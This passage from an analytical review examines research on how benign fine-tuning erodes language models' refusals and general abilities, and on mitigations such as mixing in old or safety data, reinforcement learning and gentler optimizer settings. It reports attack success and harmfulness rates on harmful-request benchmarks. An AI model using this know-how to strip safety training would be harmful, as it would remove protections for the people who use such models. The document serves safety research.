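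Another theory predicts a different start to the erosion. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proves, in a simplified model of training, that further fine-tuning mainly displaces what a model learned from its smaller datasets. Safety data is tiny compared with pre-training data, so safety behavior should erode first. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes the earlier paper's experiments as showing that larger models declined quickly at first and then more slowly. A brief accelerating phase could still precede the quick decline, but only frequent measurements during the first few steps would reveal it.

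### Does the evidence support the fourth power?

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the geometry, but not the exponent. They used 100 safe answers to estimate how strongly safety depends on different directions in two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. A few directions dominated, as the theory requires. They didn't measure the bend toward those directions, because the computation was too expensive, and they didn't plot safety loss against training time. They cite earlier work in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps, but many steep curves would fit that observation.

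Springer and colleagues also calculated an overlap score, which estimates how far fine-tuning moved a model's weights in the sensitive directions. They compared it with harmfulness on 520 AdvBench requests after training on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the datasets that did more harm from those that did less, with one exception. With LoRA, it did not clearly track harm. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original measurements miss. They present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but a developer can calculate it only after fine-tuning the model, because it requires the changed weights.

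They also state that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their results include two exceptions. Llama 3.2 3B had an average harmfulness score of 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics. These exceptions count against the broader claim that safety loss is unavoidable, but they don't refute the theorem, which applies only when its conditions hold.

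One result from Guo and colleagues supports the idea that starting fine-tuning in a harmless direction offers limited protection. They selected 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. With one selection method, attack success after fine-tuning was still 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. This is consistent with a fine-tuning path that bends toward unsafe behavior, but also with other explanations.

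The proof itself has a gap. The formula for safety loss is an approximation, and its error can be as large as a constant times the cube of the total distance moved. The total distance grows in proportion to t, because most of the movement is in directions that hardly affect safety. The full lower limit therefore has the form

safety loss ≥ A × t⁴ − B × t³

where A and B are positive constants. For small t, the cube is larger than the fourth power. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. Once t is smaller than B/A, the right-hand side is negative, and the inequality says nothing useful about a loss that can't fall below zero.

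In the appendix, Springer and colleagues write down the cubic error, then drop it in the next step without showing that it is small enough to ignore. They do the same in an extended proof that allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training. Stronger assumptions might repair the argument, for instance that safety is exactly flat along the initial path. Without such a repair, the fourth-power law is a conjecture about the start of fine-tuning that has not been fully proved or directly measured.

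### Are refusals erased or bypassed?

Such laws describe a model's outputs, so they can't show whether fine-tuning erases refusal behavior or only suppresses it. Guo and colleagues argue that it is suppressed. They took a model with extra safety training, fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, and examined its internal state layer by layer as it began to answer harmful requests. The signal for words that begin a refusal still grew stronger through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words now rose earlier and ended up higher.

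Guo and colleagues then copied the internal state of the safe model's final layer into the fine-tuned model at the first word of the answer, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the final layer controls whether the model refuses or complies. The result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the model does almost nothing after the final layer except turn that layer's state into token probabilities, so copying the state is close to copying the safe model's first word.

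Recovery is more informative, because its speed suggests that much of the original safety training survived fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 were enough. By comparison, Guo and colleagues had used 256 safety examples in one version of the original training and about 10,000 in another. Starting the answer with a fixed apology also reduced attack success, in one model from 59.6% to 2.1%, without changing any parameters. However, a model may continue a refusal only because its answer already starts like one.

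The experiments of Luo and colleagues may explain why recovery can be so quick. Their bilingual model, fine-tuned on English alone, largely stopped writing in French long before 100 update steps, but its representations of French began to decay only after that point. When they brought French back into the training data before the decay, the model recovered it immediately. After the decay, it relearned French much less readily.

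Benign fine-tuning data usually contains no refusals, just as the English text contained no French. If refusals behave like French, a company could restore them with little training after a short run but might need more after a long one. Luo and colleagues did not test refusals, and they found the same separation in their code models only in some cases. Guo and colleagues needed 50 safety examples after the longer run, instead of 10, which is consistent with gradual decay. But that run had also severely damaged the models' general ability, which could have made any kind of relearning slower.

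## Can a model learn the new task and forget less?

Kalajdzievski's conclusion that early stopping can't avoid forgetting applies to conventional fine-tuning, in which the model sees only the new data. Later researchers changed the data, the training method or the optimizer settings. Some measured general ability and others measured harmful answers, but success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the other.

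### Mixing in old data

One simple way to reduce forgetting is to include some of the model's original training text during fine-tuning. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tested this at Apple in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pre-trained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the parameters on one of 12 kinds of text, such as arXiv papers, emails or computer code. They studied 1,500 runs, with pre-training data making up 0% to 5% of the training mix.

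They measured only general ability, using the rise in the models' loss on pre-training text. The models had no safety training, so the results don't cover refusals. They took each measurement when the loss on unseen text from the new domain was lowest, just before overfitting, so the models forgot even with early stopping.

The formula that fitted their results is

pre-training loss after = pre-training loss before + A × D^β / [(1 + Bp) × N]^α + E

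D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of model parameters, and p is the fraction of old data in the mix. The other letters are positive constants, fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting grows with D because a larger dataset takes more steps to learn, and the model drifts further during those steps. Forgetting shrinks as N grows. Adding old data has the same effect in the formula as using a larger model, since it multiplies N by 1 + Bp.

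For arXiv papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, E is 0.06, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. For the smallest model, with 41 million parameters, and 30 million fine-tuning tokens, D^β is about 175 and N^α is about 430,000. The middle term is then 1,523 × 175 / 430,000 = 0.62, and adding E gives a rise of 0.68. If 1% of the mix is old data, 1 + Bp is 6.44, and the model forgets as if it were 6.44 times larger. The middle term drops to 0.16 and the total rise to 0.22.

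| Parameters | Rise in loss without old data | Rise with 1% old data |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

By Bethune and colleagues' formula, 1% of old data removes about two-thirds of the rise in loss in the smallest model and one-third in the largest, although they write in their abstract that it "prevents the model from forgetting". Most of what remains in the largest model is E, which no amount of old data removes. They attribute E to their learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pre-training and so undid some of its final refinement.

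The old data had little effect on how well the models learned the new domain, although they needed more training steps. The models therefore forgot less for the same amount of learning, which improves on the trade-off Kalajdzievski measured. The benefit depends on the domain. According to the formula, 1% old data reduces forgetting as much as a 92-fold increase in model size for mathematics problems, but less than a fourfold increase for Wikipedia, which already resembles the pre-training text.

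The formula's average error is 0.49% of the whole pre-training loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. If the loss were 3, the error would be about 0.015, or a fifth of the 0.07 rise in the table. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting large amounts of forgetting than small ones.

The model needs only a small amount of old text. In one run, it had seen only about 600,000 old tokens by the time it reached its best result. But when a long run repeated a very small pool of old text many times, the model overfitted to that pool and forgot more of the rest. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may not have the original pre-training data, and Bethune and colleagues didn't test substitutes.

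### Larger models and larger adapters

Forgetting falls as N grows in this formula, whereas Kalajdzievski found that it rises with LoRA rank. The two results are compatible because N is the size of the whole model. A larger model has spare capacity, which is how Marek and colleagues explained their similar result.

Raising the rank lets the model learn more in a given number of steps without adding capacity to the original weights, so the extra learning causes extra forgetting.

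However, Bethune and colleagues pre-trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so their larger models were also trained on more text. Their formula can't separate the effect of size from the effect of longer pre-training.

### Mixing in refusals

The equivalent for safety is to mix harmful requests paired with refusals into the fine-tuning data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes this as common practice. Qi and colleagues tried it when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, and measured safety directly.

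| Safety examples added to Alpaca | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%, so even the best mixture undid less than half of the increase. Using 1,000 safety examples instead of 500 brought no further improvement. Qi and colleagues think this is because OpenAI had trained the original refusals with human feedback, while the added examples only gave the model refusals to imitate.

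This result is weaker than the one for old data, but the two experiments measured different things and mixed in different kinds of data. Bethune and colleagues used a sample of the same data the model had learned from. Qi and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's safety data and used a public set instead, so their experiment doesn't show how well a developer could do with its own safety data.

### Training on the model's own answers

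In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it keeps the model close to where it started.

Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer to a question 50% of the time, a common correct answer 40% of the time and an unusual correct answer 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reward both correct answers. If it eliminates the wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in proportion, their probabilities become 80% and 20%, and the KL divergence from the starting model is ln 2, or 0.69. If a supervised dataset contains only the unusual answer, the model learns to give that answer 100% of the time. This model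 is just as accurate, but its KL divergence from the starting model is ln 10, or 2.3.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting one. Real neural networks don't meet all of these conditions, so the proof explains why training tends toward that model but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

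In their main language experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. They measured forgetting as the drop on six general benchmarks, none of which tests refusals. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar gains only with substantial forgetting.

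They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method, and the best they found was the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. To test it with little compute, they trained a small network to answer an image of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even). They measured forgetting as the network's loss of accuracy at recognizing clothes. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

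Supervised training can also have this advantage. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. A company could therefore reduce forgetting with ordinary fine-tuning if it chose its example answers well.

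*Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that reinforcement learning forgets less but gives weaker support to the KL law. A larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting, and the correlation between the two across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27).

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a possible reason. Staying close to the old model on the new task protects old abilities only if the new data is similar enough to the old data. This matters for refusals because a mathematics dataset contains no harmful requests. A model trained on one could stay close to the old model on mathematics and still change its response to a request for malware.

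### Model size in the two studies

Shenfeld and colleagues also repeated the supervised chemistry experiment with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three lost a substantial part of those abilities in reaching high accuracy on chemistry. This seems to conflict with Bethune and colleagues' finding that larger models forget much less.

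However, the sizes they tested don't overlap, and the benefit in Bethune and colleagues' formula shrinks as models grow. With the arXiv constants and 30 million tokens, extending the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.09 at 3 billion parameters and 0.07 at 14 billion, and E makes up most of both figures. The formula therefore predicts little difference within the range Shenfeld and colleagues tested.

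It doesn't explain why their models forgot so much. The two teams measured different things, and a small rise in average loss can accompany a large drop on a particular benchmark. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared models at equal accuracy on the new task, while Bethune and colleagues trained each model to its own best result.

### Does reinforcement learning preserve refusals?

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards affects safety. In this method, a program checks whether the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. They sent each model 1,418 harmful requests from five test sets, and a judge model decided whether each answer was harmful. This counts harmful answers rather than refusals, but the two are closely related.

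On average, the harmfulness rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning while maintaining safety. The results for individual models are less reassuring. The table gives harmfulness rates on the largest test set, which has 1,000 requests.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
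|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
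| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Only a mathematics model improved on this test, and it had already answered most of the requests harmfully. The instruction-tuned models, which had more safety to lose, all became somewhat more harmful. The increase was largest in the 32-billion-parameter model, although its results on the four smaller tests barely changed. The average therefore hides a small loss of safety in the models most like those companies fine-tune.

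That loss is still much smaller than after supervised fine-tuning, but the supervised models had also learned far more. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 13.3% to 16.7% after reinforcement learning, while the two supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The teams behind the supervised models had also used different training data. Cho and colleagues therefore don't show that reinforcement learning reduces safety less for the same amount of learning. The Qwen2.5-7B run is more encouraging, since it raised the score on another mathematics test from 64.6% to 78.2% with only a small rise in harm, but it used a base model that hadn't been through the usual chat and safety training.

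Cho and colleagues also prove that safety stays constant if, for each prompt, whether an answer earns the reward is independent of whether it is safe. But the proof treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the way forgetting happens. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change its answer to a harmful request that never appears in training.

### Gentler optimizer settings

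A company that keeps ordinary supervised fine-tuning can still choose the learning rate and batch size. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches (16 to 64 examples instead of the recommended 128) generally made the model more harmful. They suggest that larger and less stable updates push the model further from its safety training. Smaller batches also mean more updates per epoch, which may account for part of the effect.

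In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches combined into each update and the number of epochs, mainly on Llama 2 7B chat. They trained for longer when gentler settings slowed learning. They measured safety by the share of 520 harmful requests that the model did not refuse, and general quality with MT-Bench, which scores answers to varied instructions on a scale from 1 to 10.

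| Method | Dolly: unsafe answers | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: unsafe answers | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Best settings found | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

Better training settings reduced unsafe answers about as much as mixing in safety examples did, without any safety data. They also helped other models. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the share of unsafe answers after training on Dolly fell from 63.5% to 13.3%.

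The standard settings may exaggerate the improvement a careful company would see. Kim and colleagues used 8 examples per batch on each of two processors, far fewer than the recommended 128. But Qi and colleagues used the recommended settings for their main results on the same model and datasets, and harmfulness still rose, so a larger batch alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this.

It is also unclear whether the safer models had learned as much. MT-Bench measures general instruction following, and a model can do well on it by keeping abilities it had before fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the models at equal loss on Dolly or Alpaca, as a test of Kalajdzievski's trade-off would require. Even their own measures gave mixed results, with MT-Bench scores rising on Dolly but falling on Alpaca. The Llama model tuned on Dolly also scored lower on complex but harmless requests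 (74.8 instead of 80.5).

The safety measure is also limited because it counts an answer as safe if it contains any of a list of phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "illegal", so a harmful answer with a warning can pass. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests where a judge model scores the answers, better settings reduced the attack success rate only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

Weight averaging gave the lowest rates in the table. After each update, the method replaces the averaged model with

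η × previous average + (1 − η) × latest weights

Kim and colleagues got their best balance with η = 0.25. The averaging is meant to keep the model near its starting point, but the formula doesn't clearly do this. If the average is kept separate from training, the starting model's direct share of it falls to 0.25 after one update and to less than one millionth after ten. If training continues from the average, each update only becomes a quarter smaller. Neither reading obviously explains such a large improvement, so the method needs independent replication.

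### The Orca result

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on samples from Orca, a collection of instructions and answers similar to the OpenOrca data that Kalajdzievski used. The model gave no unsafe answers after training on 15,000 examples, and gave them to one in 520 requests after training on 50,000. Kalajdzievski had found that training on OpenOrca removed half of the model's refusals.

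The difference may come from the tests. Kalajdzievski's prompts probably made refusal harder, and Kim and colleagues searched the answers for phrases instead of reading them. The samples and training methods also differed. Kim and colleagues suggest that Orca may be safer because it resembles safety data more than Dolly and Alpaca do, but the similarity they measured was tiny, and they doubt that it alone explains the result. Whatever the reason, the loss of refusals after training on one version of a dataset doesn't establish how much loss another version will cause.

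### Poor settings or unavoidable geometry?

Kim and colleagues attribute much of the damage to "poor optimization choices, rather than inherent trade-offs." Springer and colleagues write that fragile safety is an intrinsic result of how gradient descent moves through parameter space, rather than "a bug to be patched."

The two teams partly agree about how changes to a model's weights affect its refusals. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared while general quality declined only slowly. This fits the view that small changes in the wrong direction can do a lot of damage to safety. In Guo and colleagues' measurements, however, safety training initially made refusals less sensitive to small weight changes, and benign fine-tuning then concentrated the sensitivity in the model's late layers. If so, fine-tuning creates some of the fragility.

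The disagreement is mainly about whether fine-tuning has to move the model in a harmful direction. In Springer and colleagues' theory, a lower learning rate delays the damage, but longer training should still cause it. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, training for more epochs at the lower of two learning rates instead reduced unsafe answers from 15.56% to 8.56%, while MT-Bench scores stayed similar or improved. The theory covers only the start of fine-tuning, so this result doesn't refute it, but it is evidence against applying the theory to a whole run.

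Springer and colleagues also don't predict how much safety a particular model will lose, so a small remaining loss would be consistent with their account. For a company choosing its settings, the size of the loss matters more than whether it is exactly zero, and Kim and colleagues have the stronger evidence about size. Their best settings removed more than half of the unsafe answers after fine-tuning on either Dolly or Alpaca. But 8% of the harmful requests still succeeded after Alpaca, so better settings alone did not solve the problem.
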